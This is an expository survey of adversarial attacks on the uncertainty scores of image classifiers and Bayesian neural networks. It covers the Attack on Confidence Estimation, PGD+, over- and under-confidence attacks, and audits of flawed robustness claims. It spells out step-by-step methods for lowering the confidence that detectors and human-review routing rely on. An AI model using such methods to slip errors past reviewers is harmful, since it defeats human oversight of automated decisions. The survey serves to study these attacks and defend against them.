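An attacker can do harm by changing only a classifier's uncertainty score, because people often use uncertainty to decide which predictions to check. For example, a lender might grant loans automatically when its model is confident that the applicant will repay, and send the other applications to a clerk. If an attacker raises the model's confidence for applicants it wrongly predicts will repay, those applications no longer reach the clerk, even though the model's accuracy stays the same.

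### The Attack on Confidence Estimation

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, turned this idea into an attack on image classifiers, which they called the Attack on Confidence Estimation. It raises the network's confidence in its wrong predictions, lowers its confidence in the right ones, and keeps every label. For each image, the attacker takes three steps:

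1. Find the label that the network predicts and compute the gradient of its confidence in that label with respect to the image. Keep only the sign of each component, written $\eta$.
2. If the label is right, replace the image $x$ with $x - \epsilon\eta$, which lowers the confidence. If the label is wrong, use $x + \epsilon\eta$, which raises it.
3. Run the network on the new image. If the label has changed, halve $\epsilon$ and repeat step 2. If 15 attempts all change the label, leave the image as it was.

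Suppose a system accepts any prediction with a confidence of at least 0.7. It labels one photograph correctly with a confidence of 0.9 and another wrongly with 0.6, so it accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one. If the attack moves these values to 0.65 and 0.8, the system does the opposite, although both labels stay the same. Very small changes to the images can be enough because neither image has to cross a decision boundary.

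The attacker has to know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. An attacker who only wants confident loan approvals, right or wrong, does not need the labels.

### Effects on softmax, dropout, ensembles and SelectiveNet

Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each network, they ranked the predictions by confidence, computed the error rate among those above each possible cut-off, and averaged these error rates.

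A ResNet50 network mislabels 24% of the photographs, so ranking its predictions at random would give an average error rate of 24%. Ranking every error first would raise the average to $e(1 - \ln e)$, where $e$ is the share of all predictions that are wrong, or 58% for this network. For MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the two averages would be 28% and 64%.

The table gives the average error rate when the attacker has full access to the model. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. A deep ensemble averages the softmax probabilities of several separately trained networks.

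| Uncertainty estimate | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.0005$ | $\epsilon = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of 3 ResNet50s | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet50s | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout entropy, attack on softmax | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout entropy, attack on entropy | 9.4% | 32.3% | 58.8% |
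| MobileNetV2, dropout variance, attack on softmax | 12.0% | 37.1% | 62.4% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout variance, attack on variance | 12.0% | 32.2% | 45.3% |

At $\epsilon = 0.005$, the attack came close to the worst possible ranking for both single networks. The changes were often smaller than this limit, because the attacker had to halve $\epsilon$ to keep the label the same. The average $\epsilon$ for ResNet50 was 0.0022, about half of one brightness level in a standard 256-level image. The smaller setting of 0.0005 matters less in practice, since rounding to whole levels would erase the change.

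Ensembles resisted the smaller attack better than a single network did, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones. Most of this advantage disappeared at 0.005.

Against dropout, attacking the ordinary softmax score with dropout off usually did more damage than attacking the dropout score. The one exception at $\epsilon = 0.005$ was a VGG16 network with ten dropout passes, where attacking the entropy directly gave an average error rate of 52.1%, compared with 40.8% for the softmax attack. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect the softmax attack usually works better because the softmax score gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner had also done better against dropout variance after removing the variance from their loss.

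SelectiveNet has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, a version built on ResNet18 accepted 64.8% of images and mislabelled 0.12% of those. Attacking its softmax score at $\epsilon = 0.005$, with the share of accepted images held constant, raised this error rate to 7.96%. The network mislabelled 5.17% of all images, and accepting all of these errors would have given a rate of 7.98%, so the rejection output rejected almost none of them.

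Galil and El-Yaniv also tried a black-box version, in which the attacker can see only the labels that the target network predicts. They computed the changes on ten other ResNet50 networks and relied on them transferring to the target. At $\epsilon = 0.005$, the average error rate rose to 43.7% on a ResNet50 target. On four other types of network it rose only to between 19% and 24%, which is slightly better than a random ranking. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, those four reached 30% to 36%, which is worse than random.

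### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Uncertainty should also be high on images from outside the training distribution, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Any confident label for such an image is wrong, so the attacker does not have to change the prediction. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) used projected gradient descent to raise the model's confidence in whichever class currently scored highest.

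They trained some models on MNIST and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts, and trained others on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN. They attacked deep ensembles and three estimators that need only one network. DUQ measures how far an image's features are from the centre of each class, while DUE and SNGP put a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each model rejected because its confidence was below 0.9.

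| Estimator | NotMNIST, unaltered | NotMNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, $\epsilon = 0.016$ | SVHN, $\epsilon = 0.063$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 39% or 43% | 76% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 65% | 52% | 98% | 90% | 70% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% | 0% |

The paper gives two different figures for the plain ensemble on SVHN at a limit of 0.016. More surprisingly, larger changes made this ensemble reject more images: 59% at a limit of 0.031 and 76% at 0.063, compared with 53% with no attack. Zeng and his co-authors suggest that the best limit differs between datasets. However, an attacker can always use less distortion than the limit allows, so a higher limit cannot make the attacker weaker.

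The likely cause is that they attacked ensembles with a single long step, which can overshoot. They chose one step to match the one-step examples used in adversarial training, but used ten steps against the other three estimators. The 76% therefore does not show that the ensemble was robust, and the ensembles' results are not comparable with the others.

Zeng and colleagues also did not report how often the models rejected ordinary MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, which makes the rejection rates hard to judge.

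### Hiding errors and flooding reviewers

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, separated two goals. If $U$ is the uncertainty score and $\delta$ the change to the input, the attacker solves

$$\text{minimise} \quad \gamma\, U(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| < \epsilon$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is an over-confidence attack, which lowers the uncertainty score so that people or other software trust predictions they should check. In security terms, this damages the system's integrity. With $\gamma = -1$ it is an under-confidence attack, which damages availability by raising the score so that people or software distrust good predictions or have to review them.

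A single altered input can be enough to hide an error, and nobody may notice because the system accepts the input. Attacks sometimes hide errors without being designed to. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that three standard attacks on the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also lowered its predictive entropy on most of 16 datasets.

Flooding requires altering many inputs, and the extra review work soon becomes obvious. Suppose a hospital's model reads 10,000 scans a week and sends the most uncertain 5%, or 500, to a doctor. If an attacker makes 2,000 scans look uncertain, the doctor receives about 2,400. The hospital could raise the threshold until only 500 remain, but the altered scans may fill most of those places, leaving the model's errors on unaltered scans unchecked.

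Researchers usually measure a detector's false positive rate on natural images, sometimes with random noise added. That rate does not show how many false alarms an attacker could cause with an under-confidence attack.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, built both kinds of attack with the added requirement that the predicted label stay the same. For under-confidence, their attacker minimises the gap between the probability of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. They also combined the two kinds in the same way as Galil and El-Yaniv, and proved a limit on the damage. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. At worst, a classifier with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes has a confidence of 1 in every wrong answer and $1/K$ in every right one, so the error is

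$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

A more accurate classifier lowers this limit only slightly. With ten classes, the limit is 0.91 at 90% accuracy and 0.95 at 50%.

One of Obadinma and colleagues' defences raises low confidence scores, on the assumption that most of a good classifier's predictions are right. This may reduce false alarms, but it also lets more errors past a fixed threshold. They reported that all the defences they tried still had significant limitations.

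Raising uncertainty without changing the label may be harder than lowering it. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) reduced a network's confidence in a correctly labelled photograph of a Samoyed dog from 40.1% to 2.3%. But in their CIFAR-10 tests, under-confidence attacks distorted calibration less than ordinary attacks did, since an image near the decision boundary easily crosses it. The paper is an unfinished draft with blank results tables, so this is only weak evidence.

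### Over-confidence attacks on classification and segmentation

Ledda and his co-authors tested only over-confidence attacks in 2023. They compared three ways to lower the uncertainty of dropout networks and ensembles:

- The minimum variance attack directly reduces the variance between sampled predictions.
- The auto-target attack pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class, as an attacker who wants a misclassification would.
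- The stabilising attack pushes the average prediction towards the class that the model already favours, right or wrong.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 150 steps of projected gradient descent with 30 sampled networks and L-infinity limits from 1/255 to 8/255. The stabilising attack worked best against dropout. The auto-target attack was slower because it first had to push the image through the uncertain region around the decision boundary. An attacker who does not need a wrong label can skip this step, so an estimate that resists ordinary adversarial examples may be less resistant to an over-confidence attack.

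At 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance of a five-network ensemble to around $10^{-6}$ and that of networks trained with dropout to around $10^{-4}$. Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust method and dropout the most robust. Galil and El-Yaniv made a different comparison, so their finding that ensembles resist better than single networks does not necessarily contradict this. Lower variance also does not necessarily mean worse detection. Both values are far below the 0.02 threshold that Carlini and Wagner used, so a detector with that threshold would miss the attack in either case.

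A further test mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the models had not learned. Without an attack, the models tended to reject the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images first. As the attacker altered the unfamiliar images more strongly, the models eventually rejected the familiar ones first.

Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, so they produce a map of uncertainty instead of a single score. Ledda and his co-authors attacked such a model, with dropout on, using photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset of everyday objects, and a perturbation limit of 2/255. The minimum variance attack lowered uncertainty overall but had less effect along the edges of objects, where the predicted class changes from one pixel to the next. They therefore tried to make the model assign the same class, usually "background", to every pixel. This removed the edges and lowered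 the uncertainty across the whole image.

This attack does change the output, making objects disappear from the segmentation. A doctor looking at a medical scan could see an empty segmentation map marked as certain. However, the published evidence is two example images, which show that the attack can work but not how often.

### Does adversarial training protect uncertainty?

Early evidence on whether adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates was mixed. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an EfficientNet network trained partly on adversarial examples. At $\epsilon = 0.0005$, its average error rate was 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary version, but at $\epsilon = 0.005$ it was 57.0%, slightly higher than the ordinary version's 55.3%. They concluded that such training gave no significant protection.

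Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argued that it does protect uncertainty, and that defenders need no special method. Their proof covers two classes. Let $z$ be the true probability of class A for some input, and $\alpha$ the probability that the network gives it. Ordinary training has its lowest loss at $\alpha = z$. In adversarial training, an attacker can shift the network's probability by up to $\beta$ in either direction, so the loss becomes

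$$-z \log(\alpha - \beta) - (1 - z)\log(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

which is lowest at $\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$. For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this gives $\alpha = 0.74$. The network becomes less confident, and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits.

They concluded from this that an over-confidence attack must reduce entropy by more, because the entropy starts higher. They concluded that an under-confidence attack also becomes harder, because entropy peaks at the decision boundary and adversarial training keeps inputs from crossing it.

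Neither conclusion follows from the proof alone. In the example, the attacker can move the probability from 0.74 up to 0.94, where the entropy is 0.33 bits, lower than the 0.47 bits of an unattacked ordinary network. This is true in general, since $\alpha + \beta$ equals $z + 2\beta(1 - z)$, which is never below $z$. The attacker can also move the probability down to 0.54, where the entropy is 0.995 bits, without changing the label. Adversarial training helps only if it makes $\beta$ much smaller than for an ordinary network, and the proof does not compare the two values of $\beta$.

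The experiments covered 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Ledda and his co-authors ran 150 steps of projected gradient descent, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For each image, they measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy the attacks reached. For all but one model, the mean span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet. If they used natural logarithms, as seems likely, the maximum possible entropies are 2.30 and 6.91, so the attacker could move the entropy by an average of 15 to 40% of the full scale on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 33% on ImageNet.

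The excluded model had a span of only 0.149, but its design is known to give misleading gradients, and Ledda and colleagues marked its result as unreliable. They included no ordinary networks for comparison and relied on their 2023 results to claim that ordinary networks do much worse.

Six of the CIFAR-10 networks were also tested on detection. The attacker altered 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes outside CIFAR-10 to lower the entropy of the network's predictions, and a detector had to use that entropy to separate them from 8,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The table uses the paper's labels for the networks. Robust accuracy is accuracy against ordinary adversarial examples, and the last two columns give the detector's area under the ROC curve.

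| Network | Robust accuracy | Mean uncertainty span | Area, no attack | Area, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | 70.7% | 0.374 | 0.836 | 0.674 |
| C13 | 67.7% | 0.347 | 0.816 | 0.651 |
| C5 | 67.3% | 0.380 | 0.823 | 0.655 |
| C9 | 66.6% | 0.560 | 0.818 | 0.642 |
| C4 | 66.1% | 0.555 | 0.830 | 0.676 |
| C14 | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.840 | 0.348 |

Five of the detectors kept roughly half of their advantage over chance. The detector on C14 did much worse than chance, although C14's robust accuracy was only about two points below C4's. High robust accuracy therefore does not guarantee a robust uncertainty score. The span is also an imperfect guide, since C4's span is 60% larger than C13's but its detector did slightly better under attack.

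A network protected this way is also less confident in general, so it will send more natural inputs to a reviewer unless the defender changes the threshold. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes a similar effect in conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Adversarial training makes these sets larger even for unaltered inputs, and an attacker can enlarge them further without removing the right label.

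The 2024 experiments measured only the entropy of single networks' predictions, not disagreement between dropout passes or Bayesian samples. The over-confidence attack also raised the network's confidence in whatever label it already predicted. Ordinary adversarial examples lower even C6's accuracy by 22.6 percentage points, and Ledda and his co-authors did not test how certain an attacker could make the network about the resulting wrong labels.

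## 2024: Bayesian neural networks tested again

In 2018, Gal and Smith tested a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) network that came much closer to exact Bayesian inference than dropout does, but they never attacked it in a way that also lowered its uncertainty. Over the next few years, other researchers reported that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks on their accuracy too, without any special training, and some papers began to treat this as well known. In "Attacking Bayes" (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024), Feng and colleagues checked both claims. They corrected the code behind several earlier results and then attacked new networks trained with four inference methods.

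### Errors in the cats and dogs experiment

Smith and Gal had found that mutual information could weakly separate adversarial photographs of cats and dogs from a benign group of natural and noisy photographs. Feng and colleagues found three errors in Smith and Gal's code.

One error involved batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales a network's activations. During training, the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Afterwards it should use fixed values stored during training, but Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode. They also ran the natural, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, so the detector could have picked up differences between batches instead of between images.

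Another error was in the code that clipped the noisy photographs' pixel values to between 0 and 1. The values were on a scale of 0 to 255, so clipping made the images nearly identical. The network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them, so the detector accepted them. Because they counted as benign, accepting them made the ROC curves look good even though the detector was rejecting natural photographs along with adversarial ones.

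The third error was applying the softmax twice. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network outputs an average of softmax probabilities, which a second softmax flattens. In a ten-class problem, the resulting loss is 1.46 when the network gives the true class a probability of 1, and only 2.46 when it gives a wrong class a probability of 1. The correct loss ranges from 0 to infinity.

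Feng and colleagues argue that the doubled softmax weakens an attack, but the doubling probably mattered little for classifying cats and dogs. With two classes, both versions of the loss depend only on the probability of the true class, and both rise as that probability falls. Their gradients therefore point in the same direction, and an attack that uses only the gradient's sign takes the same steps, apart from rounding errors.

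With the errors fixed, accuracy on the accepted images stayed flat or fell as the detector rejected more images, so detection was no better than chance. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. A 40-step attack ran into shrinking gradients, so Feng and colleagues also attacked the network with dropout off and then lowered its uncertainty with dropout on. This two-step attack cut accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector. They did not publish corrected areas under the ROC curve, so the size of the error in each of Smith and Gal's figures is unknown.

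### Why a Bayesian network might have no gradient to follow

The claims about accuracy had a theoretical basis. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) considered the limit of unlimited data and very large networks. In this limit, every network in the posterior fits the data manifold perfectly, so the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold and can slope only in directions that leave it. They argued that for every network whose loss slopes one way, the posterior contains another whose loss slopes equally in the opposite direction. The average gradient is then zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow.

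*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for infinitely wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes. The proof assumes that the data lie on a flat subspace.

A zero gradient at a natural image does not rule out adversarial examples nearby. Suppose the data lie on a line, and a posterior consists of two networks. At a distance $s$ to one side of the line, one network gives the true class a lead of $5 + 20s$ logits and the other gives it a lead of $5 - 20s$. At $s = 0$, the two slopes cancel and the average probability of the true class is 0.99. At $s = 0.5$, one network gives the true class a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0, so the average falls to 0.50 even though the gradient at $s = 0$ was zero. The model becomes uncertain in this example, which a detector could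 pick up. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only attacks that use gradients.

### From 97% to 2.19%

To test the theory, Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 MNIST images with 15 steps of projected gradient descent and an L-infinity limit of 0.1. A network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still classified 97.0% of them correctly. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.1 reduced the network's accuracy to 85.0%.

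They took the failure of the gradient attacks as support for their theorem. But for at least 12% of the images, random changes found an adversarial version within the limit that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues had listed this pattern as a warning sign that a search is failing.

Feng and colleagues traced the failure to the code. The attack averaged the gradients of individual networks instead of using the loss of their average prediction, and it applied the softmax twice. The logits were also so large that the gradient was exactly zero for many images. In a two-class problem, for instance, if the true class leads by 200 logits, the other class has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing the logits by 100 reduces the lead to 2 and gives the other class a probability of 0.12, so the gradient is no longer zero. They attacked this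 rescaled network and then tested the original one on the resulting images. Its accuracy on them was 2.19%, compared with 95.89% on natural images.

The two headline figures are not directly comparable because the corrected attack took 40 steps instead of 15, and its distortion limit was apparently 0.3, three times the original. Some of the fall from 97% must come from the larger limit.

The criticised researchers do not seem to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to a reply is a revised version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues, which cites work from 2023 and has new experiments at the original limit of 0.1. The table compares the results on MNIST.

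| Test | L-infinity limit | Accuracy, HMC | Accuracy, variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues, random changes | 0.1 | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| Carbone and colleagues, 15 gradient steps | 0.1 | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| Feng and colleagues, 40 corrected steps | 0.3 | 2.19% | 0.07% |
| Bortolussi and colleagues, 15 gradient steps | 0.1 | 86.4% | 50.8% |

In the revised experiments, the HMC network's accuracy fell only five points under attack, from 91.4% on natural images to 86.4%, while an ordinary network of the same design kept an accuracy of 33.4%. Bayesian networks also did better than ordinary ones when Bortolussi and colleagues used a gradient-free attack, which estimates slopes by querying the model. However, their gradient attacks still average the gradients of individual networks, one of the faults that Feng and colleagues had identified. A corrected attack on the HMC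 network at a limit of 0.1 would show how much of the 86.4% reflects real robustness, but neither group reported one.

Other evidence suggests that the faults matter even when the limit stays the same. Feng and colleagues found the doubled softmax and the averaged gradients in the code for a 2021 paper on certified robustness by Wicker and colleagues. That paper's HMC network was 40% accurate under attack on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Feng and colleagues expected about 6% from a correct attack at the same limit of 0.1.

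The audit also covered a 2021 defence by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty during training to make a Bayesian network more robust. Zhang and colleagues tested it by attacking a single randomly chosen network instead of the average prediction. They also used a step size of 100,000 for pixel values between 0 and 1, according to the code that Feng and colleagues reprint (Feng and colleagues' text gives 10,000). With steps that large, clipping sends almost every pixel to the edge of its permitted range at each step, so the attack can never settle on a smaller change. At a limit of 0.16, accuracy was 11.38% under the faulty attack and 4.22% under the corrected one.

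Researchers had already reduced the accuracy of Bayesian networks by sampling several networks from the posterior to estimate the gradient, as Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) noted in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*. The larger gap in the evidence was about detection, because nobody had tested whether an attacker could also make a modern Bayesian network report low uncertainty on its wrong answers.

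### Four methods of inference and a two-stage attack

Feng and colleagues trained new networks with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, parameter-space variational inference and function-space variational inference. Parameter-space variational inference is another name for Bayes by Backprop, which Rawat and colleagues had tested in 2017. Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the functions that a network can compute, instead of over its weights. Rudner, one of Feng's co-authors, had helped to develop it, and Feng and colleagues considered it the best approximate method for estimating uncertainty. They used HMC only on a small network with about 100,000 parameters.

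The attacks used the standard L-infinity limits for each dataset: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the whole model and could sample from its posterior.

Their attack on detection, PGD+, has two stages. Let $\bar{p}(x)$ be the average prediction of ten sampled networks and $\hat{y}$ the label that the model gives the original image. For the first 40 steps, the attacker raises the cross-entropy loss $J$ for that label:

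$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(\bar{p}(x_k), \hat{y}))\}$$

For the next 40, the attacker ignores the label and lowers predictive entropy:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla H(\bar{p}(x_k)))\}$$

Both stages keep the image within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the second stage gets no extra distortion. Suppose that in a two-class problem the first stage ends with a probability of 0.7 for the wrong class, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. The easiest way to lower the entropy is to raise that probability. At 0.99 the entropy is 0.08 bits, less than the 0.19 bits of a natural image that the model classifies with a probability of 0.97.

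PGD+ ignores entropy until the image should have crossed the decision boundary, so it avoids getting stuck on the uncertain side, which can happen with a joint loss. Feng and colleagues found it stronger than either 80 steps against accuracy alone or an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals. But the second stage does nothing to keep the label wrong. If the true class still leads with a probability of 0.6 after the first stage, lowering the entropy pushes the image back towards a confident correct answer.

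### Reading average selective accuracy

The detector ranked the inputs in a test set, half natural and half adversarial, by predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain inputs, raising the share rejected from 0% to 99% in steps of one percentage point. They measured accuracy on the remaining inputs at each step and averaged the results.

Suppose the model classifies all 50 natural images correctly and all 50 adversarial ones incorrectly. Accuracy is 50% before the detector rejects anything. A perfect detector rejects the adversarial images first, so accuracy rises to 100% by the time it has rejected half the inputs. The worst detector rejects the natural images first, so accuracy falls to 0%. With a random detector, accuracy stays at 50%.

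The exact averages are about 84.7% for the perfect detector and 15.3% for the worst. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% because they assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the detector rejects images, but it follows a curve. For example, when a perfect detector has rejected 25 adversarial images, 50 of the remaining 75 predictions are correct, which is 66.7% instead of the 75% that a straight line would give.

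The table gives the scores under attack. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks have four layers, and the CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-18s, which are too large for HMC.

| Dataset | Method | Fast gradient sign | PGD, accuracy only | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
| MNIST | Parameter-space | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% |
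| MNIST | Function-space | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 76.22% | 47.73% | 41.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 75.31% | 31.92% | 28.89% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Parameter-space | 62.03% | 30.68% | 24.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Function-space | 69.59% | 30.94% | 24.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Parameter-space | 82.38% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 85.16% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

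Three of the one-step scores exceed the supposed maximum of 84.7% because the attack often failed. For instance, the HMC network still classified 21.44% of the one-step MNIST examples correctly, so a detector could accept those without harm.

Except for HMC on MNIST, every score under the iterative attacks is below 50%, so rejecting uncertain inputs made the accepted predictions less accurate. This happened even under plain PGD, where the attacker knew nothing about the detector. In 2017, dropout variance had caught 95% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10, but that attack stops near the decision boundary. PGD uses its whole distortion allowance and pushes the image well past the boundary, to a point where the model is confident.

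On CIFAR-10, the three methods still classified 4.2% to 5.3% of images correctly after the PGD attack. Feng and colleagues expected a more carefully tuned attack to bring such figures close to zero. The remaining accuracy probably comes from images that the model had already misclassified. PGD+ pushes an image away from the label that the model gives it, so if that label is wrong, the image may move to the right one. In nearly all the tests, the accuracy left after plain PGD was between 70% and 100% of the model's ordinary error rate, which suggests that plain PGD worked the same way. For example, the dropout network misclassified 5.9% of natural CIFAR-10 images and classified 4.2% of the attacked images correctly. An attacker who knew the true labels would avoid this by leaving the misclassified images unchanged.

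These accidental corrections are also why the CIFAR-10 scores are near 20% instead of 15.3%. If PGD+ corrected as many images as plain PGD did, a detector that rejected every natural image before any attacked one would score between 18.9% and 19.8%. The three actual scores are between 19.7% and 20.1%, so detection on CIFAR-10 did about as badly as it could.

### When the second stage made the attack weaker

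Adding the second stage lowered the score in nine of the eleven cases. On CIFAR-10, the score for parameter-space inference rose by 0.11 points, far less than the variation between runs. For dropout on MNIST, it rose from 24.58% to 27.33%, but the reported spreads of 1.21 and 1.78 are large enough that this rise could also be due to chance.

Another possible reason is that the second stage returned a few images to their true class. Such images raise the average sharply, because an image with the right label and almost no entropy is accepted at nearly every threshold. If this happened to only 1% of the altered images, the score would rise by two or three points. An attacker can easily avoid the problem by running both attacks on each image and keeping the better result, so the higher score does not show that dropout defends against PGD+.

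### Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo resist the attack?

Feng and colleagues conclude that their iterative attacks essentially defeat detection for all four methods. The HMC results fit this conclusion less well. On MNIST, the HMC network still had a detection score of 60.16% under PGD+, about 30% of the way from chance to perfect detection, although plain PGD had reduced its accuracy to 0.57%. Its errors were also less confident. Its average negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors heavily, was 4.45, compared with 10.03 to 10.84 for the other three methods. On Fashion-MNIST, the HMC network scored 41.30%, which is worse than chance but at least 12 points above the others.

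Smith and Gal had argued that better inference would leave fewer places where a model is wrongly certain, and the HMC results agree with that. The three approximate methods do not fit this pattern. Function-space inference, supposedly the best of them, had the lowest PGD+ score on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues write that it is the most robust of the three on ResNet-18 networks, but the methods' PGD+ scores on CIFAR-10 differ by only 0.36 points, and function-space inference did worse than dropout under plain PGD.

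An attack that defeats an approximate method does not necessarily defeat the exact Bayesian posterior that the method is meant to approximate. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, found that variational inference and three other common approximations do not update beliefs consistently. For instance, when these methods are trained on data in stages, they lose information from the earlier data.

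It is also unclear how close this HMC network came to the exact posterior. Feng and colleagues describe training on 10,000 MNIST images, discarding the first 100 samples and keeping the next 100. Only 20 steps of size 0.001 separated each sample from the next, so neighbouring samples were probably very similar, and all 100 may come from one small region of the posterior. They report an accuracy of about 96% for this setup but 99.26% for the network in their main results, so the description may not match the network they attacked.

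The attack may also have been too weak. Compared with plain PGD, PGD+ lowered the score for function-space inference on MNIST by 21 points, but lowered the HMC score by only three. Either the HMC network has few confident errors within the limit, or the second stage did not find them. The defender averaged 100 networks, while the attacker used ten at each step. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more than ten. Ten were enough to destroy the network's accuracy, but evading the detector is harder because nearly all 100 networks have to agree on the same wrong class.

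An attacker who knows the model could use all 100 networks at every step, which would take about ten times as much computation. Däubener and colleagues point out that the computation needed for sampling matters less to an attacker, who needs only one adversarial example, than to a defender who has to test many models. The attacker could also choose a wrong class in advance and keep a term for it in the second stage. Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout used a fixed target class this way and succeeded 98% of the time. Until someone tries a similar attack on HMC, 60.16% is the result of one attack, and a stronger one could lower it.

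### Attacks on the detection of unfamiliar images

Detecting unfamiliar images is a common use for Bayesian networks. Feng and colleagues tested MNIST models on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, Fashion-MNIST models on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 models on house numbers from SVHN. Half the images in each test set were familiar and half were unfamiliar. The attacker altered only the unfamiliar images. Any label the model gave these images would be wrong, so the attacker tried only to lower the model's uncertainty.

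| Dataset | Method | No attack | PGD against uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 83.92% | 47.16% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.88% | 20.01% |
| MNIST | Parameter-space | 83.92% | 18.03% |
| MNIST | Function-space | 84.10% | 15.45% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 77.57% | 45.14% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 77.14% | 21.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Parameter-space | 75.26% | 16.81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Function-space | 76.75% | 15.15% |
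| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.51% | 15.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Parameter-space | 79.16% | 15.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 80.54% | 15.24% |

Without an attack, the MNIST models came close to the maximum of 84.7%. Under attack, all three CIFAR-10 models fell to the minimum of about 15.3%, meaning they rejected almost every familiar photograph before rejecting any altered house number. Zeng and colleagues had already made unfamiliar images look familiar to ensembles and other estimators, and Feng and colleagues extended this to Bayesian networks.

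The one-step attack was much weaker, especially on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the scores by only two to six points. A defender who tested only against that attack would have concluded that the detectors were robust.

The HMC scores were again higher than the rest, but at 45% to 47% the detector did slightly worse than chance. This test also helps to explain why the network resisted PGD+. The attacker did not need a particular label here, so the resistance cannot come only from a conflict between changing the label and lowering the entropy. At least with this attack, the HMC network's entropy was itself harder to lower.

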